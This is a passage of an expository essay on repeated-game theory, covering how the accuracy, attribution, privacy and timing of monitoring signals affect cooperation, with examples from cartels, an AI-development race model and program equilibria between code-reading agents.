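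Better signals can also add equilibria in which one trader exploits the other. With perfect monitoring and a discount factor of 0.9, the plan in which only A sends for ten rounds and both send from round eleven was only just an equilibrium. Suppose instead that each trader has a separate public alarm, and both defect forever if a trader's alarm sounds in a round when that trader was supposed to send. If each alarm is wrong one time in a hundred, A's average payoff from the plan is about −0.09. A would do better to keep every parcel, so the plan is no longer an equilibrium. If each alarm is wrong one time in a thousand, A's average payoff is about 0.03 and A goes along with the plan. A was less exposed to exploitation when false alarms were more common, because they made the promised cooperation from round eleven too uncertain to be worth ten parcels.

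Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. One such pair is the crude alarm and an inspector who visits in one round out of ten, at random and without notice, and never makes a mistake. The inspector is not more informative in Blackwell's sense, because most rounds go unobserved. But the inspector raises no false alarms, so traders who cooperate can average the full 2 at a discount factor of 0.9. This works from about 0.83 upwards. At 0.8 it fails, while the crude alarm still supports some cooperation. Kim and Obara show more generally that, for very patient players, a sharper signal that arrives only sometimes is at least as useful as a blunter one that always arrives, since these players can ignore the rounds without a signal and wait.

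These results all concern public signals about what the players did, with stage-game payoffs held fixed. Kim and Obara also cite models in which better information about something else, such as upcoming demand, shrinks the set.

### Knowing which trader defected

The shared alarm sounds just as often when A defects as when B does, so the only available response hurts both traders, however patient they are. If the AI system instead reports separately on each trader, the plan can shift some later payoff from A to B after a bad report on A. A still has a reason to send, and the traders jointly lose much less from a false report because B gains part of what A gives up.

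Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned this idea into a folk theorem for noisy public signals. Under their conditions, sufficiently patient players can reach the same range of payoffs as under perfect monitoring, even though they never observe each other's actions directly. The central condition is that the players have some pattern of play in which, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. The players' strategies can then punish whoever is responsible more heavily over many rounds, even if no single signal identifies that player.

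A further condition, which applies to each player separately, is that each action must produce a pattern of signals that the player could not reproduce by mixing other actions. Otherwise, a player could change behaviour without changing what the monitors detect. The summary *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005) states that signals are usually rich enough for the version in which players punish by returning to a stage-game equilibrium when there are at least as many possible public outcomes as actions that any two players have between them. The traders have four actions between them, so a single alarm, which can only sound or stay silent, has too few outcomes. Two separate alarms have four outcomes, which meets the requirement.

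With two separate alarms, the traders can get as close as they like to 2 each if they are patient enough, even at the crude error rates. They aim for slightly less than 2, which leaves room to shift payoff between them as reports come in. The more patient they are, the smaller each shift has to be relative to the whole, and the closer to 2 they can aim. So a system that attributes conduct to individuals can be more useful than one that is better at detecting that something went wrong. Plate readers and transaction logs can link conduct to individuals, which a city's crime rate can't do. But attribution helps sustain every agreement in the set, including the lopsided ones.

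### How accurate the monitoring has to be

The folk theorem for noisy signals fixes the monitoring and then asks for enough patience, which is an awkward guide if both are limited. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let the two vary together. For any equilibrium and any way a player might depart from it, they prove that

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ),

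where all three quantities are averages over the course of play, with later rounds discounted. Detectability measures how far the deviation changes the distribution of signals. For an alarm that goes from p to q it is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which is about 7.1 for the crude alarm and 97 for the accurate one.

The inequality holds because deterring a tempting deviation requires signals that respond to the player's action, and later payoffs that respond to those signals soon enough for the player to care. If detectability is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ, players behave on average almost as they would if there were no future, so the traders mostly defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. Almost every payoff combination that improves on the stage-game equilibria can arise in equilibrium when the public signal consists of separate reports on each player, detectability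 is much larger than the discount rate, and no signal is extremely rare.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player's action produces a public signal that is right with some fixed probability. If the signal is right 51 per cent of the time, their bound rules out mutual cooperation in equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.99 and limits it to about 75 per cent of play at 0.999. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the bound is above 99 per cent even at a discount factor of 0.9. The bound doesn't guarantee that players can cooperate that much, but it suggests that better AI monitoring makes the most difference where current monitoring is close to uninformative, and that beyond a moderate level of accuracy, detection is no longer what limits cooperation between two patient parties.

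The bound also applies to software agents that deal with each other many times a second. Dividing a day into more rounds raises each round's discount factor, as greater patience would. But if evidence accumulates steadily, each shorter round also yields less of it. Detectability and the discount rate then fall in the same proportion, so faster play brings no advantage.

Giving all the signals to one central system doesn't help either. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their bound for a version of the game in which a neutral mediator receives every signal and privately recommends an action to each player, while the players see none of the signals. This arrangement makes the best possible use of the information, so any outcome it can't achieve is also impossible under any other distribution of the signals.

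### Watching millions of people

David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will be abandoned if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people could not. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) start from this observation in *Repeated Games with Many Players* and find that whether a large group can cooperate depends on how much the monitoring system reveals per person.

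Their first example shows why noise matters so much in large groups. A group plays a prisoner's dilemma, and the only signal is a light that goes on if anybody defects. Without errors, this signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because when the others cooperate, each member's choice determines whether the light goes on. But if each member defects by accident 1 per cent of the time, the chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 does so in a given round is about 0.00004. The light is then almost always on, and one more defection makes no visible difference.

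In general, let N be the number of players and C the channel capacity of the monitoring, a measure from information theory of the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about what happened to each individual. If

(1 − δ)N/C

is large, so that the information per head, C/N, is small next to the discount rate, cooperation is impossible. This assumes that each player's actions are subject to some noise of their own, independent of everybody else's. At a given discount factor, the information required therefore grows in proportion to the group.

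Systems that report only an aggregate fail this test as groups grow. A market price, the level of fish in a lake or the output of a team carries a limited amount of information, however many people contributed to it. Ratings on platforms like eBay and Airbnb pass, as Sugaya and Wolitzky point out, because each participant has a separate record, so the total information grows with the number of participants. AI that watches millions of people and keeps a record of each passes for the same reason. On this theory, AI would help large groups cooperate mainly by keeping individual records, which used to be practical only in villages and small trades.

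The monitoring system doesn't have to watch everyone all the time. Under random auditing, it publicly reveals each player's outcome in each round with some small probability, independently of the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a folk theorem holds if this probability is large compared with (1 − δ) log N. Because the requirement grows with the logarithm of N, a group of a million needs roughly twice the audit rate per person of a group of a thousand by this condition. The result is about limits, so it shows how the required rate scales but doesn't give the rate for any particular town.

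The response also has to target individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky study equilibria in which the players' future payoffs all move together, as in a price war or the abandoned meadow. The best such scheme punishes everybody when the number of good outcomes falls below a threshold. In a large group, one person's conduct hardly ever decides whether the group passes, but the group fails fairly often by chance, so the punishment does a lot of harm and deters little. If the threshold is low enough to make failure rare, one person's conduct is so unlikely to decide the result that the penalty would have to be enormous. Cooperation of this kind requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with the group's size, even if the monitors see every individual outcome.

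The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel, has more than 7,000 members and accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales. Members who break its rules can have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and can eventually lose their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that members comply because they fear a general price war.

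The impossibility result limits only the average temptation to defect across players, so a few players may still resist large temptations. If one seller supplies thousands of buyers and only the seller can cheat, cooperation can be possible even with very little information per player, because the monitors need to watch only the seller. Where the conditions for cooperation do hold, a folk theorem applies again, and there are many equilibria.

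### Private reports and the value of talking

Suppose each trader runs their own AI system and neither sees the other's reports. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the difficulty of such games to the players' lack of shared information. If trader A punishes trader B after a bad private report, B may mistake the punishment for a new defection.

In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) limit what players can achieve here without talking. Given the players' average behaviour, no player can be able to gain more than ε by committing in advance to a single fixed action. The size of ε depends on the discount factor and on how much one player's deviation changes the signals the others receive. A trader who always keeps back gains exactly 1 for each parcel they would otherwise have sent, so if ε is 0.05, neither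 trader can send more than about 5 per cent of the time.

Talk can lift them above this limit, even though it has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can verify it. In Awaya and Krishna's construction, the players publicly report their private signals after every round. A formula combines the reports into one score, and a low score makes punishment more likely. The scheme needs noisy signals that agree closely when everybody cooperates and less closely when somebody defects. A defector then can't easily cover it up, because the false report would have to match signals that only the others have seen. If defection made the signals agree more, talking would not help.

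*On Communication and Collusion*, an earlier paper by Awaya and Krishna (2016), applies this to firms that can secretly cut prices and see only their own sales. For a given discount factor, it identifies conditions under which firms can collude almost perfectly if they talk, but always fall short of that if they don't. Under perfect or public monitoring, players have nothing to report because they have all seen the same thing. Awaya and Krishna note that communication then leaves the set of equilibrium payoffs unchanged, provided the players can already coordinate on some public random event.

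Extremely patient players may not need to talk. Awaya and Krishna cite a proof by Takuo Sugaya that the folk theorem holds under very general conditions with private signals and no communication. The benefit of talking is therefore clearest when the discount factor is fixed and signals are poor. An AI system that posted both traders' reports to a shared log would give them common information without relying on either to tell the truth.

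### When the AI systems are the players

Monitoring can also happen through AI models that give advice. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a few AI providers, each advising a large population of clients who meet at random and follow its advice. Each provider wants its own clients to do well overall. After every round, it learns what happened in its clients' games, but it never learns which provider advised the other player.

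This fairly indirect monitoring is enough for a folk theorem. Shaki and colleagues prove that patient providers can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. Their standard of equilibrium, which is looser than subgame perfection, is that no provider can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma, the sustainable outcomes include both general cooperation and arrangements in which one provider's clients do much better than another's. Concentrating millions of decisions in a few AI models doesn't reduce the number of equilibria once the models interact repeatedly.

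Traders can cooperate even in a single round, for a reason unrelated to monitoring, when the same provider advises both sides of a deal. Suppose one provider advises 90 per cent of the traders and another advises the remaining 10 per cent. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it does best to tell them all to send. The small provider's clients also mostly meet the large provider's clients, so it tells them to keep back. With the traders' payoffs, this is the only equilibrium, and the large provider's clients average 1.7 while the small provider's average 2.7. Shaki and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example. If each provider advises only one side, the outcomes are those of the original game, and in the traders' case everybody defects.

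### Equilibria that survive doubt about the discount factor

Many of the constructions behind these theorems depend on the players knowing the discount factor exactly, which real traders rarely would. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which equilibria remain if the same strategies must be optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. The name refers to Blackwell, who applied the same test to decisions by a single person. How many equilibria this requirement rules out depends on the monitoring.

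Under perfect monitoring, requiring a strategy to remain an equilibrium across a range of discount factors rules out little. The trigger strategy meets this requirement because it is an equilibrium at any discount factor of at least 1/3. A folk theorem also still holds, with a slightly different minmax payoff. The minmax payoff changes because some punishments require the punishers to randomise, and they will do so across a range of discount factors only if their options give them the same payoff in the current round.

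Noisy public signals make randomising more useful, so the test has more equilibria to remove. Cavounidis and colleagues consider signals equivalent to an alarm that sounds with probability 0.1 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both do. For the traders, the formula 2 − p/(q − p) then gives only 1 each. If each trader instead keeps back about one parcel in twenty at random, the best equal payoff rises to about 1.04. This is because two simultaneous defections are very likely to set off the alarm, so occasional random defection makes the alarm better at detecting defection. But a trader randomises only if sending and keeping back are equally attractive, and the later payoffs that make them so have to match the discount factor exactly. If the traders are slightly more patient than the plan was designed for, the two choices are no longer equally attractive. Cavounidis and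 colleagues show that, without a public randomising device, the only random behaviour that generally survives is a stage-game equilibrium.

Suppose signals are private and the two traders' AI systems make their errors independently. Once the actions are fixed, A can't use its report about B to infer what B has seen or is about to do. A's best action is therefore the same after a good report as after a bad one, unless A is indifferent between rewarding and punishing B. Any cooperation has to rely on that indifference, which holds only at particular discount factors. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only outcome that doesn't rely on it is defection in every round.

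So under one form of monitoring, the game's only robust outcome is permanent defection, which the optimists hope to eliminate. If both traders saw the same reports and the signal were good enough, robust cooperation would be possible again. Permanent defection would also be robust, because it is optimal for both traders at every discount factor.

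## When seeing more makes cooperation harder

Better public signals can't shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs, because players can agree to ignore the added information. But when a player learns something privately, or before choosing a move, such an agreement may fail because the player can use the information to defect more profitably. Extra observation can then reduce how much cooperation players can sustain, or require them to be more patient.

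*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes a standard example of information hurting the people who receive it. Two sellers each bring a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If neither knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the monopoly profit. If a forecaster tells them the weather before they pack, both bring whatever will sell and split a smaller profit. The forecast reveals nothing about what either seller did, whereas the paper's own results cover the less obvious case where the harmful information is about the other players' past actions.

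### Cartels that hid their members' sales

In the model, each of several firms has a home market, where its costs are lowest, and demand in each market rises and falls. The group earns most if every firm charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the other markets. The choline chloride cartel worked this way. Its European and North American members agreed to leave each other's markets. A firm breaks such an agreement by entering the other markets and slightly undercutting the firms there.

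More information about rivals' prices and sales can help firms detect defection, help the group adjust its prices to current demand, and help a defector choose when and how to defect. The first two effects favour transparency, so Sugaya and Wolitzky isolate the third by assuming that firms don't need the information for the other two. In their model, a firm always notices when a rival enters its home market, and it can set its best home price without knowing about conditions elsewhere. All firms know one another's costs, so they can punish a defector as harshly as possible by selling at cost. A more technical assumption keeps a signal about one price from directly revealing anything else.

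Under these conditions, each monitoring system has a lowest discount factor at which the firms can sustain the agreement. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that making the system more informative, in Blackwell's sense, never lowers that discount factor. If some further conditions hold, chiefly that every combination of market conditions and signals can occur, a strictly more informative system raises it.

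One of their examples shows why seeing more can make defection more tempting. At a price of P, a market buys 3 − P units when demand is weak and 4 − P when it is strong, and a foreign firm's cost is 1 per unit. Demand stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9, so home firms charge 1.55 after weak demand and 1.95 after strong demand. A foreign firm that defects and sees only total industry sales, which never change in this example, can't tell which markets are strong. In a market it knows nothing about, its best choice is to charge just under 1.55, for an expected profit of about 1.07. If it could see every firm's sales, it would charge just under 1.95 in the strong markets and just under 1.55 in the weak ones, for an average profit of about 1.35. The punishment would be the same in both cases, so firms would have to be more patient to resist the larger gain.

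This is consistent with Kandori's expansion result, which assumes that all players see the same signals and base their play on those signals alone. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend that result to changing markets, provided all firms can see the market conditions. In their main model, however, the signals are private, and a firm can't be forced to act on a noisier version of what it knows.

The conclusion also changes if the information has other uses. In one example, two firms may fail to notice a rival's entry, and more precise information improves both detection and what they learn about foreign demand. The firms need the least patience to cooperate at an intermediate level of precision, and they need more, by the same amount, at either extreme. If last round's demand doesn't help predict this round's, full transparency is best. In another example, better forecasts help the group set prices but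 also help a defector, and the best level of precision is higher for more patient firms.

Transparency can hurt even when market conditions never change. Suppose firm 1 must sometimes charge a low price to discourage firm 2 from entering its market, but is so impatient that it will do so only if it can charge a high price in the next round. If firm 2 sees the low price, it knows a high one is coming and enters. A mediator can solve this by telling firm 1 to alternate between low and high prices, without telling firm 2 whether the high prices fall in odd or even rounds. Firm 2 then never thinks a high price is more than 50 per cent likely, so it stays out. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though they say a more complicated plan would widen the range.

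Secrecy helps the cartel because a member's gain from defecting depends on what the others are doing. It can't help the two traders in this way. A trader who keeps back a parcel gains 1 whether or not the other sends, so knowing the other's plans doesn't make a single defection more profitable. Permanent cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3, however little the traders see.

Real cartels have deliberately limited what their members know about each other's sales. At meetings of the isostatic graphite cartel in Italy, the firms passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so they learned only the total. Producers of copper plumbing tubes at first shared a spreadsheet of each firm's deliveries, but from 1998 they received only aggregate figures from a statistical bureau, even though their cooperation had become closer. National certification labels had made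 foreign tubes easy to spot, at least until 1995, which fits the assumption that firms notice entry.

The cartels' use of coarse information may have other explanations. For example, firms may report more honestly if their rivals can't see the figures, though some cartels had outsiders audit their members. The statistical evidence is also weak. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on coarse information divided markets among their members, compared with ten of twenty others, a difference that is not statistically significant. In *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, Wolitzky told MIT News that "it would be nice to have a very thorough characterization" of when information helps colluding firms and when it hurts them.

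### A secret bid in Kumatori

Firms in the Japanese town of Kumatori took turns winning construction contracts at prices they had agreed on. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) uses court records to study how this bidding ring handled an unusually large contract. In August 2006 the town invited five members to bid for a public housing project about 17.5 times the size of their average project. The ring had chosen Imakatsu Construction to win, but the contract was so large that each of the other four was strongly tempted to undercut Imakatsu.

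After the town's briefing, the ring collected the project plans from the other bidders and kept them until the day before the auction, which made it hard for them to estimate their costs. The others got their instructions on the day of the auction instead of two days earlier, and nobody told them what Imakatsu would bid. They bid between 705 and 723 million yen, and Imakatsu won with 630 million. The gap was 11.4 per cent of the town's reserve price (the most it would pay), compared with an average of 0.94 per cent in the ring's other auctions. According to the court, the organisers put the losing bids above 700 million yen to make it hard for the other firms to guess the lowest bid.

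Kawai and colleagues explain this with a model of two firms that have equal costs and take turns winning, with the help of a mediator. Measure bids as profit above cost, and let L be the value to the designated loser of staying in the ring. If the loser knows that the winner will bid b, it can bid slightly less and take nearly all of b, so the winning bid can't safely exceed L. If the winner draws its bid at random and keeps it secret, a loser who bids b wins only when the secret bid turns out higher. The loser stays loyal if, for every b it might try,

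b × (chance that the winning bid exceeds b) ≤ L.

The winner can therefore often bid more than L. For example, it can bid above 1.5L up to two-thirds of the time. A winner that draws a low bid may be tempted to raise it, so the mediator, who knows what it was supposed to bid, starts a punishment if it does. At a discount factor of 0.9, the average winning bid can be about 1.64L if the reserve price is high enough. On small contracts, the reserve price is below L, so the winner has nothing to gain from secrecy.

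In the journal version, Kawai and colleagues calibrate the model to the ring's bids and estimate that randomising may raise profits by about 56 per cent. The court records document that the ring hid a planned action from its own members to stop them from defecting. They don't give the reason for every precaution, though, and a single auction can't show that the winner chose its bid at random.

The model assumes that everybody sees all the bids after each auction, so only upcoming bids are secret. A ring could therefore benefit from perfect records of past bids and still be hurt by software that accurately predicts the designated winner's next bid.

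### Publishing the alarms later

Delaying a report can help even when everyone eventually sees it. With the traders' crude alarm, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the best average payoff from mutual cooperation was 1.875 when they heard the alarm after every round.

Suppose the AI system records the alarms but publishes them only after every second round. The traders consider ending cooperation only if the alarm sounded in both rounds. Two false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.01, and one defection raises it to 0.09. This increase is smaller than before, so the punishment has to be harsher, but the same punishment now deters defection in either round. The expected loss from false alarms is 0.125 per pair of rounds instead of 0.125 per round. At a discount factor of 0.9, the traders toss a weighted public coin after two alarms to decide whether to end cooperation, which they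 do about 80 per cent of the time. Their average payoff is about 1.93.

Prompt reporting would ruin this plan. If the alarm didn't go off in the first round, both traders would know they couldn't be punished for that pair of rounds, and both would defect in the second. An agreement to ignore the early report wouldn't hold, because each would gain by using it.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare three changes: lowering the interest rate, shortening the period for which players are committed to an action, and shortening the delay before they receive accumulated information. Under perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less cooperation possible when the interest rate is low. Sugaya and Wolitzky point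 out that this analysis covers only equilibria in which all players behave the same way as one another after any public history.

Delay also has a drawback, because it requires more patient traders. The two-round plan needs a discount factor of about 0.88, and publishing every third round would need about 0.985, while the crude alarm with immediate reports supports some cooperation from 0.4 upwards. Delay would also help patient traders less if the system reported on each of them separately.

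### An alarm that reacts less

*Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a noisy public signal in which making the signal less sensitive to the players' actions expands the set of equilibrium payoffs. In the limit, the players reach full efficiency. This happens because the players can use private strategies, which depend on a player's own past actions as well as on the public signal and which Kandori's earlier expansion result does not cover. A companion paper, *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2003), shows that private strategies can sometimes use the same information much better than strategies based on the signal alone.

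A calculation for the traders shows how this can happen. With the alarm that sounds with probability 0.1 if both send, 0.2 if one keeps back and 0.9 if both do, traders who always sent could average no more than 1. Instead, each trader can send nearly always, occasionally keep a parcel back at random, and consider punishing the other only if the alarm sounds in a round when they kept back themselves. In that round, the alarm's probability is 0.2 if the other trader sent and 0.9 if the other kept back, a much clearer difference than 0.1 against 0.2. Very patient traders can average close to

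2 − 0.2/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 1.71.

If the middle probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the alarm doesn't react when only one trader defects, and the plan in which both always send and watch the alarm no longer works. Yet the private plan improves, because each occasional test now produces fewer false alarms, and the limit rises to 1.875. If the alarm almost never sounds unless both defect, the limit approaches 2. However, the second alarm isn't simply a noisier copy of the first, and Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank the two.

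This kind of cooperation is fragile because the random tests, like other deliberate randomising, depend on the exact discount factor. The paradox is therefore more useful as a counterexample to the rule that better monitoring makes cooperation easier than as a reason to install worse alarms.

Knowing more about what others can see may also do harm. Kamada and Kominers (2010), in *Information can wreck cooperation*, construct a game with private monitoring in which the achievable equilibrium payoffs shrink when players learn more about one another's sources of information.

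### Races in which the runners see one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

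Suppose two teams consider losing the race as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities can be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, it chooses a safety level of half its capability, and the average risk of disaster is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, and the average risk rises to 5/12. But knowing the rival's capability doesn't always add risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the average risk is 2/3 whether each team knows only its own capability or both.

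The size of the lead also matters. In the public version, a team can take every precaution if it is visibly far ahead, but two visibly level teams take almost none. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk.

These races are one-shot games, so no team can punish another in a later round. The teams observe capability, which they use to judge how much safety they can give up and still win. Monitoring would change the incentives in a different way if it revealed safety precautions to an enforcer or let teams make their own precautions conditional on their rivals'.

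### Partners who stop checking

So far, players have been able to observe each other without losing any payoff. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), players lose some payoff each time they check what a partner did, and trust is a decision to check less often. In the paper's main trusting strategy, a player starts with tit for tat and checks every round. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by 3, the player usually cooperates without looking and checks only 25 per cent of the time. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit for tat permanently.

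Perret and colleagues simulated how this trusting strategy fares in a population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful ones, with an average of 50 rounds per match. The alternatives were always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat, and a deceptive strategy that cooperates just long enough to win trust and then defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common when checking had an intermediate cost. Adding the trusting and deceptive strategies raised cooperation at every checking cost the researchers show, but it made little difference in coordination games without errors, where players who always cooperated could do well without paying to check.

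If AI made checking free and players never made mistakes, the trusting strategy would lose its advantage over tit for tat. The two would do equally well against cooperators and permanent defectors, but the trusting player would take about four rounds on average to catch the deceptive strategy, while tit for tat would catch it at once. Monitoring would then replace trust and protect players from those who exploit trust.

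Mistakes give players another reason not to check each other's moves. When two players use tit for tat, one accidental defection can start a long run of retaliation, whereas a trusting player often never learns of the defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy raised cooperation most when players made errors in about 2 to 3 per cent of their moves. But Perret and colleagues set the checking cost in these simulations at 0.25, a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation, so the results don't show how much of the benefit would remain if checking were free. They leave AI agents with lower checking costs than humans to future work.

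A player with free monitoring could get the same protection by seeing every mistake and forgiving some of them. That requires a strategy that tolerates occasional defections, which tit for tat doesn't do. Checking could also still cost money when cameras are nearly free, because someone may have to judge what they recorded. A buyer with a complete video of a parcel being packed may still need an expert to tell whether the goods are fake.

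## When the players' decision rules are visible

If software agents make the traders' decisions, each agent may be able to read the other's code before it acts. Each can then respond to a planned defection in the same round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium even between traders who will never meet again. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are many unequal outcomes.

### Programs that read one another

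In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players choose programs instead of moves. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the others, and a computer runs them all to determine the moves. In a program equilibrium, no player gains by submitting a different program.

Suppose traders A and B each submit a program that sends the parcel if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps it. The texts match, so both send and each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program keeps its parcel, and A gets 0 at best. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a single round, however impatient the traders are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

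Tennenholtz generalised the idea into a folk theorem. The common text can prescribe any combination of moves, including random ones, and can hold anyone who submits a different text to the minmax payoff. Suppose both traders submit a text under which A always sends and B sends with probability 1/2. A then averages 0.5 and B averages 2.5. A has no reason to submit another program, because B's program would then keep back and A would get at most 0. In the traders' game, programs of this kind can reach every payoff in the folk theorem's region without requiring patience.

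In some games, players can't reach every feasible payoff by randomising independently. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which each of two players fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, both get 0. To average 5 each, exactly one of them must give way, and they need a joint lottery to decide which. Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game has a set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover all the feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minmax payoff. The devices are voluntary, so either player can play the game without committing.

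A person can also serve as a commitment device. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible ones. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they reach a cooperative equilibrium. But hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because a flexible lawyer would be aggressive towards a tough one, so neither spouse gains by switching.

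### Cooperation without identical code

Cooperation that depends on exactly matching texts is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two copies of Tennenholtz's program will defect if somebody adds a comment to one of them. Traders who hired different programmers would have to agree on every character of the text.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead built programs that try to prove how the opponent will behave. One program cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

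When two of these programs meet, each seems to need the other to commit first. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that neither has to. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate.

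A real program can't search forever, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell later named the length-limited program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and showed that it cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. They also described CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than DupocBot, because the same argument works with cooperation and defection swapped. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the two programs meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the moves turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects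 because it never cooperates with a defector.

Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs that both begin by simulating the opponent would never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise does what the opponent does against it. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every simulation above it copies that move, so both cooperate. Suppose a trader's opponent uses this program. If the trader sends with probability q, the trader's average payoff is

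3ε + (2 − 3ε)q,

which is highest at q = 1 as long as ε is below 2/3. At ε = 0.05, a trader who always keeps back gets only 0.15. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation-based programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so an added comment makes no difference.

Analysing arbitrary code has been harder in practice. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models may make such analysis more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that models can write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

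### Eight programs playing the traders' game

Duclaux and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with the traders' payoffs. They first prove that if nobody randomises in an equilibrium of the original game, programs can reproduce that equilibrium no matter how much they can learn about each other. Each player submits a program that makes the equilibrium move and ignores everything it learns about the opponent. A player who switches programs can then change only their own move, which can't raise their payoff because the opponent still makes the equilibrium move. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium for the traders at every level of transparency.

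To see which other equilibria exist, the researchers worked out what happens between every pair of programs in a small library.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
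| EBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it |

Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcomes mathematically instead of running the programs, and checked the proofs in Lean.

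With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both traders always cooperate and each gets 2. They can use DupocBot alone or mix it with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, but each has to choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. Another group contains a single equilibrium, in which each trader picks CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both cooperate if CooperateBot meets itself or OBot, or if EBot meets itself, so the probability of mutual cooperation is

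1/4 + 1/3 + 1/36 = 11/18,

and each trader averages 1.5. In the remaining group, the traders use DefectBot, sometimes mixed with OBot, and both always defect.

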